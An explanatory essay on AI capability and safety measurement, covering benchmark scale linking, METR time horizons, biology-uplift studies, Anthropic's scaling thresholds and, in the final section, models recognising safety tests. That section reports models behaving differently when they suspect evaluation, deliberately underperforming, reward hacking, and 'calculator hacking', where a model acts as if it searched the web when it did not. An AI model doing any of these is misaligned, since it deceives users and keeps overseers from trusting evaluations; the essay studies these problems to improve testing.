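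The simple line also treats the old readings as exact, but they contain random error, which usually makes a fitted slope too shallow. Costa acknowledges this and would prefer a method that allows for error in both versions. The errors in the two versions are also not independent, because the versions share tasks.

### When a constant shift is enough

Whether old scores can be converted by adding a constant can depend on the units. *WorkBench Revisited* corrects a benchmark of office tasks, and GPT-4 scores 57% on the corrected version instead of 49%. Comparing a newer model's corrected score with GPT-4's old one would overstate the newer model's progress by eight points. But adding eight points to every old score wouldn't work in general, because a model that had scored 95% would end up with 103%.

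Log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. On that scale, GPT-4's improvement is a shift of 0.32, and the same shift would move a score of 90% to about 92.5%. Whether other models' WorkBench scores moved this way depends on which tasks the repair affected. If a scoring fault penalised one model's style of answer, no constant correction would work for every model on any scale.

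Costa shows how much the choice of scale can matter by comparing MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For six models with scores on both, the slope was 1.31 in percentages and 0.98 in log-odds, so a constant shift fits the log-odds but not the percentages. With only six models, the log-odds slope could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa also warns that MMLU-Pro has different questions, more demanding reasoning and a different set of answer options. A straight-line relationship between the scores doesn't show that both tests measure the same ability.

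Evaluators can also link the old and new scales through shared tasks instead of shared models. Version 1.1 kept 102 tasks unchanged, and results on those tasks show how the old and new tasks compare in difficulty. Evaluators could then place a withdrawn model's old results on the new scale. This method assumes that the difficulty of the unchanged tasks relative to the others is the same for every model, and it fails if newer models have seen the old tasks in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

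### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this idea from two versions of a test to many separate benchmarks. Epoch AI uses models' scores to estimate one capability number for each model and the difficulty of each benchmark. Educational testers call this family of methods item-response theory and use it to compare pupils who sat different exams.

In an invented example, model X scores 60% on an old benchmark, model Y scores 90% on the old one and 40% on a new one, and model Z scores 70% on the new one only. In log-odds, Y is 1.8 ahead of X on the old benchmark, and Z is 1.3 ahead of Y on the new one. Z is therefore about 3 ahead of X, although they took no test in common, and should score about 97% on the old benchmark. With dozens of models and benchmarks, the fit uses all such chains of comparisons, so no single model matters as much as Y does here.

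The chain assumes that both benchmarks separate models equally sharply (a fuller version estimates how sharply each one does) and that they measure the same ability. It also assumes that Y is typical. If Y had memorised answers to the old benchmark, its 90% score would be too high, and so would the estimated distance between X and Z.

Nguyen and Fithian write that the index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie capability to anything outside the tests, but that this makes its numbers harder to interpret than time horizons. Readers know what an hour of human work is but have no such reference for a ten-point lead on the index. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's horizons nearly match the plain capability scores from their own statistical model once those scores are rescaled. METR's horizons may therefore measure relative ability on these tasks well, even where their values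 in minutes are doubtful.

Some people have tried to get both advantages by converting index scores into time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to models. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that the charts greatly overstate what models can do. The comparison shows that the conversion fails for that work, but not that either measurement is wrong, since a horizon should be longer for tidy tasks with automatic scoring than for messy research tasks.

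### The case for several measures

A single number can hide differences that matter to a user. If one model scores 90% on mathematics and 40% on office work, and another scores the reverse, an index that gives two equally hard benchmarks the same weight will rank the models equally, which would badly mislead a company that wants help with office work. A high overall rank doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

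An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes a more basic objection. We can usually use benchmarks to tell which of two models is better, but the size of the gap may mean very little, because a small gain in score could reflect a huge gain in real ability or almost none. If so, questions such as whether progress is accelerating have no clear answer on these scales. Nguyen and Fithian's flat region is an example. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

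That argument applies less strongly to the time horizon than to a percentage score, because the time a task takes a human has a meaning outside the test. But Nguyen and Fithian cite work in which METR found little relation between human time and models' success on questions about videos. For such tasks, a time horizon would be a poor summary of what models can do.

Costa proposes keeping a set of measures, each with a stated purpose, and identifies 16 kinds that could belong to it. They include the computing resources a model needs to reach a given score, its reliability over repeated attempts, long practical tasks, safety, people's preferences between answers, and results in real workplaces. Costa argues that none of them can replace all the others.

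The sources of the measurements matter as well as their number. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 came from version 1.1 of METR's task suite. If that suite has a fault, it may affect all 52, just as several ultrasound readings by one person may all reflect that person's habits. A result from an independent group would be more informative than another result from the same tasks.

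A set of measures also has disadvantages. Someone still has to decide what to do when the measures conflict, and a developer can advertise whichever looks best. Forecasts and safety rules also need a defined quantity, and "several things improved" is hard to use as one. Since an index is calculated from separate scores anyway, publishing the index and the scores together seems better than choosing between them, provided the scores appear where readers will see them.

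### Readings above 16 hours

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1, released about a month earlier, as nearly saturated. In early March, after correcting its fitting procedure, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, cautions against taking the number literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses.

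The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the curve depended heavily on assumptions. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. That would make it a strictly better model, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% sooner. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon even further, to just over seven hours, almost entirely because this removed a few optimisation problems on which the model did unusually well.

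In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. So it also used past trends and some information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 was probably still unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

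METR published a successor on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds some tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

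That is about 110 days, compared with 131 for models since 2023 on version 1.1. The difference alone is not evidence that progress has sped up. In January, new tasks alone changed the doubling time by more than that, and version 1.1 already gave 89 days for models released since 2024. A comparison would have to use the same models and the same period. Any link between version 1.1 and its successor must also rely on models with horizons below 16 hours, because the old measurements above that are unreliable. This excludes the strongest models, whose progress people most want to know about.

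METR has also added tasks that require judgement, and it reports their results separately. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

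## Dangerous-capability thresholds: written tests, trials with people and expert judgement

Guidelines on defibrillators gave doctors a numerical threshold, an ejection fraction of 35%, but did not specify how to measure it. AI developers have less guidance when they decide on safeguards. Each developer's safety framework describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, known as capability thresholds, and the protections the developer plans to use once a model reaches them. Most of these thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so someone has to decide which test results meet them.

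One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with catastrophic results. For such models, Anthropic plans to run classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), exempt only trusted users from them, pay outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and maintain security controls. A model reaches a separate threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

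Anthropic's thresholds used to work more like rules. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each one. Under one earlier version, the company could deploy a model only if it was well short of the thresholds or if stronger safeguards were already in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

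### From a sentence to a test result

To test whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training, an evaluator has to decide who those people are, what help they would have without the model, which tasks stand in for making a weapon, and how much improvement counts as significant. Anthropic describes the people fairly clearly. For novel weapons, it also specifies the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

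A fixed comparison matters because models improve in small steps. If each of five successive models made people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the fifth would make them about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

Anthropic doesn't specify the tasks or the size of the improvement. It says it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is probably realistic, given how quickly coding tests and METR's task suites have gone out of date, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever interprets the results.

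### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

Written questions provide the quickest evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, developed by virologists, about laboratory methods and working out why an experiment has failed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Even experts got only 21.1% right on the 107 questions that don't need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A model could score twice as high as the experts and still get more than half of these questions wrong.

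Tests like this are good at ruling out danger, since a model that knows less than the specialists is unlikely to replace them. An organiser of a laboratory trial, in an account published by METR (2026), says developers could rely on this reasoning until recently. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A score above the experts' doesn't rule out danger, but it doesn't prove it either, because a model that answers a virologist's questions well may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

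Evaluators have responded partly with harder questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item-response theory, the kind of method behind Epoch's index, to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Some difficult tasks still do, and recent models have improved most on these tasks, which researchers believe are relevant to real risks.

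Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three newer tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. With so few results, a model that predicted 15 correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 50% to 86%. In another, the model proposes new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. In the third, the model does as much as it can of a laboratory procedure in simulation, using harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds 100 tasks built on raw data from routine experiments, which are messier than the figures scientists select for publication.

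All these tests measure a model working alone, but the threshold is about people who use one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) ("in silico" means on a computer) comes closer to measuring that. It gave written tests to novices, some with AI models and some with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% on average with models and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%.

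*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports as its main result that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so novices often did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

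### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well novices could do hands-on biology work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

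There were 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each participant was in.

| Result | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
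| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | – |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | – |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row shows the main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance, and there was no benefit. They added the last row afterwards because so few people had finished. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. The models probably helped people get started and make progress, but there is no good evidence that the models helped people finish.

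The trial was too small to show much more than that. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

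Nine people completed the core tasks, four from the group that used models and five from the group that didn't. If models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If models doubled the odds of success, each had about a two-in-three chance of coming from the group that used them. The actual split is 2.4 times as likely if models made no difference as if they doubled the odds. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should still, on this result alone, put the chance of a doubling at nearly 30%.

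After the trial ended, the investigators also lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, to allow for limits on the materials they had provided. They did so before knowing who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group. Their approach is a good precedent for changing a threshold once a test is under way.

Even a much larger trial of this design would leave out part of the threat. Hong and colleagues didn't ask participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. Completing all five tasks therefore wouldn't show that someone could carry out the whole process, let alone make a weapon.

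### Why the written tests and the trial disagree

The two studies report their results on different scales, which exaggerates the gap between them. More than half the internet group completed the cell-culture task, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the success rate would have been at most 1.8 times as high. The gap is still considerable when both results are expressed as odds, as in the written study. Models multiplied the odds of success by 1.8 in cell culture and by 4.16 on the written tests.

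The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something or watching others do it. This fits the trial's finding that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, and most of the internet group managed it. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience for security.

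Bad advice from the models also played a part. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a task that required participants to choose materials from a list and a method of combining them before doing any laboratory work. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those seemed to have requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so 44 people appeared to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

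The notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

If better advice had led all 60 to choose the right materials and methods, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, a model can get better at choosing materials and methods without anyone gaining practical skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

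Participants may also have used the models badly. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify a problem. More training might have helped, but the people who used the models most were no more successful at cell culture than the rest.

Written tests are also designed around experts. The questions include the technical details a virologist would think to mention, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A model could get much better at answering well-posed questions without becoming much more useful to a novice. It could also become more useful to novices without improving much on well-posed questions, if developers made it better at drawing out the details missing from a vague request. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much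 worse than newer models do.

### Which result should trigger safeguards

A trial matches the threshold more closely, because it measures whether people do better with a model. But trials are slow. According to METR, four people worked on this one for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. In November, biosecurity researchers were still drawing lessons from what models had told novices in the summer of 2025.

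Cost is less of an obstacle. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The difference is that a developer can quickly rerun a benchmark on each new model.

METR's organiser proposes written tests for every model and trials about twice a year to check what the written scores mean in practice. The trials would amount to a series of bridging studies. If novices did much better with one model than with another that had a similar written score, evaluators would know that the written test was missing something. The plan requires that developers can tighten safeguards after release, which is possible when users reach a model through the developer's servers but not when anyone can download it.

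The trial's result could also be too low. METR points out that the trial measures a model's ability together with its users' skill at getting help from it, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A determined group might do better than volunteers with four hours of training in using AI. METR still thinks the trial showed that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

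Strong results on written tests seem to be enough reason to switch safeguards on. Waiting for a trial could leave a dangerous model without safeguards for most of a year, while unnecessary safeguards mainly inconvenience scientists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. That inconvenience will grow as models become more useful for research, but developers can reduce it by giving trusted users wider access. METR likewise advises developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows the need for them.

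Removing safeguards should require stronger evidence from a trial of current models, with practised users, that is large enough to rule out an important effect. The Active Site trial would not qualify, because its estimate for a typical task is consistent with a success rate 2.6 times as high with a model as without one. Hong and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how much help to novices is meaningful, so it is unsettled whether a 2.6-fold increase would be important. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Policymakers can use this estimate, but it is a forecast about a hypothetical result.

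One objection is that this approach turns a threshold into a permanent rule. If every new model beats the experts on written tests, the safeguards will always be on and the test results will no longer affect the decision. For biology this has largely happened already, since Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections or improve on them. New tests would then be more useful for checking whether models have reached the threshold for novel weapons, which requires stronger protections. Trials with novices can't be used to determine this, because their results may not apply to well-funded teams of scientists. Lord, Irwig and Simes similarly argued that old trials may not apply to patients whom only a new test detects. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

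### AI research ability

Developers also worry that a model capable of AI research could speed up the development of more capable models, and that other dangers would then arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic has changed both the wording of its AI research threshold and the evidence it uses to assess it.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy. In 2024 it was testing whether models could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it set two thresholds for AI research: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying only on those assessments, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's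 work, which is a question about the model's behaviour and needs different tests.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy compared AI progress with its pace between 2018 and 2024. Readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI's own contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The earlier rate must be at least as fast as the fastest that Anthropic has seen over three or more generations of models without much help from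 AI.

Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI helped researchers improve efficiency ninefold in a year but computing power only tripled, the gain would be 27. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, progress would be 1.5 times as fast, even though efficiency had improved at twice its normal rate.

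Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. In the version of 10 November, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document on the model's abilities and risks), it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

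Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. A forecast can also warn that research will speed up, whereas benchmark scores show this only after it has happened. Anthropic acknowledges that it has previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

METR had checked the evidence for an earlier period. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

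The choice of measuring instrument could easily change the result by more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. When METR changed its task suite in January, progress since 2023 looked 1.26 times as fast as on the old suite. If an evaluator measured the baseline on the old suite and recent models on the new one, a real acceleration of 1.6 would appear as 2.0. Using one suite for both periods would mostly avoid this, if that suite could measure the weakest and strongest models equally well.

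On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's July plan for this threshold doesn't include pausing releases, so the determination may not have been the reason for the pause.

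### Changing a test without changing the policy

Anthropic has already faced the question of whether replacing a test also changes the rule. Its first policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The company replaced them with tasks it considered a stronger test of the same two-to-eight-hour standard, but didn't update the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic listed this among the cases in which it had not fully followed the letter of its policy, because one could read the text as requiring an update. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better.

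Under the July version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any change to its wording, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what has changed. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel weapons to match the danger more closely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that change and another on the change to the AI research threshold.

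Replacing a test does not require this procedure, because the thresholds don't specify any tests. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that documents its evaluations and their results. It must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, but the policy's list of required contents includes neither changes in tests nor results from the old and new tests on the same model, which would show whether the new test was easier to pass.

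Writing particular tests into a policy is risky because they may turn out to be flawed. A developer that had tied a safeguard to a score on SWE-bench Verified would have been stuck with a test that rejected correct answers and that models had partly memorised. But leaving tests out lets a developer look at a model's results before deciding which test counts.

Independent review could limit that danger. At least one outside expert must review a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish its findings within 30 days, including any disagreements. But this requirement applies only when a particular model has crossed the threshold, while the November determination was about future models and the overall pace of progress.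 On a strict reading, Anthropic could meet its own threshold without having to commission a review.

METR's experience suggests how much such a review could tell the public. METR was able to examine Anthropic's figures on past acceleration and publish its own estimate. But Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November determination was based on.

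## Tests of safe behaviour when the model may know it is being tested

An AI model may recognise a test of its behaviour and act differently because of it. A heart scan can also change what it measures, since a nervous patient's blood pressure may rise and affect how the heart pumps, but the heart doesn't do this to get a better reading.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.55%. A later model with the same two rates that recognises 90% of the tests will score 0.19% and look almost three times as safe. In ordinary use, both models will do something harmful in nearly 1% of cases if they mistake 5% of real situations for tests.

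Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests on existing models. This awareness can make a model look safer or less safe. For example, a model that believes a situation is only an exercise may do things that it would not do on a real company's computers. An evaluator who knows that a model recognised a test therefore doesn't know whether the result overstates or understates the model's safety.

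### How often models recognise a test

Some of the most recent figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November together with Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic ran an automated audit in which AI models put the model under test through many invented situations. It then looked for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. An investigator with tools for interpreting these numbers reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence of awareness is weak or the awareness has no visible connection to the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a definite choice.

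*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The trend is plausible but hard to confirm, because tools for interpreting activations may work better on one model than on another.

The main complaint in cheema's essay is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. That matters more than the fact that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, which by itself would not distort the audit much. Suppose the audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, but never in that 43%. If those transcripts would otherwise have turned out like the rest, the true rate is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. But this correction assumes that the model recognises tests of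 trivial and serious misconduct equally often. Situations that tempt a model to do something drastic are probably easier to recognise, and if so, the audit is least reliable for serious misconduct.

An evaluator could measure the effect of test awareness directly by giving a model pairs of situations that differ only in how much they look like a test and comparing its behaviour. Equal rates of misbehaviour would suggest that awareness does little to distort the measurement, even if it is common.

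A model that knows it is being tested can also distort capability tests by deliberately doing badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

### What each instrument observes

Evaluators now use several instruments to study behaviour, and each shows them something different.

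| Instrument | What the evaluator observes | A likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenario | Actions in a situation that somebody wrote | The model recognises the script |
| Automated audit | Actions in many situations that another model invents | Invented situations may have the same giveaways |
| Test built from real usage | The reply to a real user's conversation | Rare events and new uses are missing |
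| Written reasoning | What the model writes before it answers or acts | The model leaves out something important |
| Internal activations | Signals inside the network | The interpretation is hard to check |

Scripts, audits and real conversations each put a model in a situation. An evaluator can also examine the model's written reasoning and activations in any of those situations, if the developer gives access to them.

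OpenAI has compared several of these approaches on one model, GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They showed each complete transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They used a monitor to check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) was being tested. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the work is overseen or scored.

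| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Test built from real usage | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scenarios that tempt a model to scheme | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

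Reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In the reward-hacking tests, an evaluator who only searched the reasoning for mentions of an alignment test would conclude that the model was aware of being tested in about one transcript in 80, while one who looked for metagaming would find it in three out of four. Mentions of an alignment test were 22 times as common in the scheming scenarios as in the reward-hacking tests, but metagaming was less common.

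The SWE-bench comparison, which appears to give the most extreme contrast (100% against 0%), isn't entirely fair because SWE-bench tests coding ability. Even a model that knew it was being tested would have no reason to mention a test of its alignment.

The first column also overstates what the model noticed while working. Williams and colleagues asked the separate copy to decide which transcripts were tests, so it knew that some were. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The first column shows how recognisable the tests are, and the other two show how often the model mentioned recognising them in writing. None of the columns shows how often awareness changed its behaviour.

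### Testing a model on real conversations

The test built from real usage looked almost exactly like real use on the first measure because it starts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removes identifying details first.

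Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of bad replies is also a forecast of the share after release. Most safety tests don't provide such a forecast. For GPT-5.4, the investigators fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, then ran the same graders on real conversations.

Across three models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with ejection fraction, the correlation can be high even when individual errors are large, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the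 actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can probably fix. If the simulation had reproduced the software perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Overall, the simulation predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well as assuming that its rates would match the previous model's. The simulation came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average accuracy was no better. Rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 cases, and the simulation came closer in 8 of them. But nobody can identify those cases until after release, and selecting them favours the simulation because a forecast of no change has to be wrong about them.

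Comparing the simulation with OpenAI's usual test is more informative. That test uses difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Only the cases where the two tests disagreed help show which is better, and behaviour after release can be used to judge which was right, as Glasziou and colleagues proposed for medical tests. The totals imply that the simulation was right in either five of five disagreements or six of seven. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 16 or one time in eight, respectively, so the evidence favours the simulation but is not conclusive.

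Comparing the forecasts with the rates measured after release isn't a completely neutral test, because the same graders produced both. If a grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to detect deception.

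Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A model working on software may use tools hundreds of times, and giving an unreleased model access to real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The investigators therefore had another model imitate the tools. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked these resources, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. A stronger model might still find differences that this judge missed.

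Outsiders can't run the test on OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but Williams and colleagues say the approach would have to be validated separately for agents.

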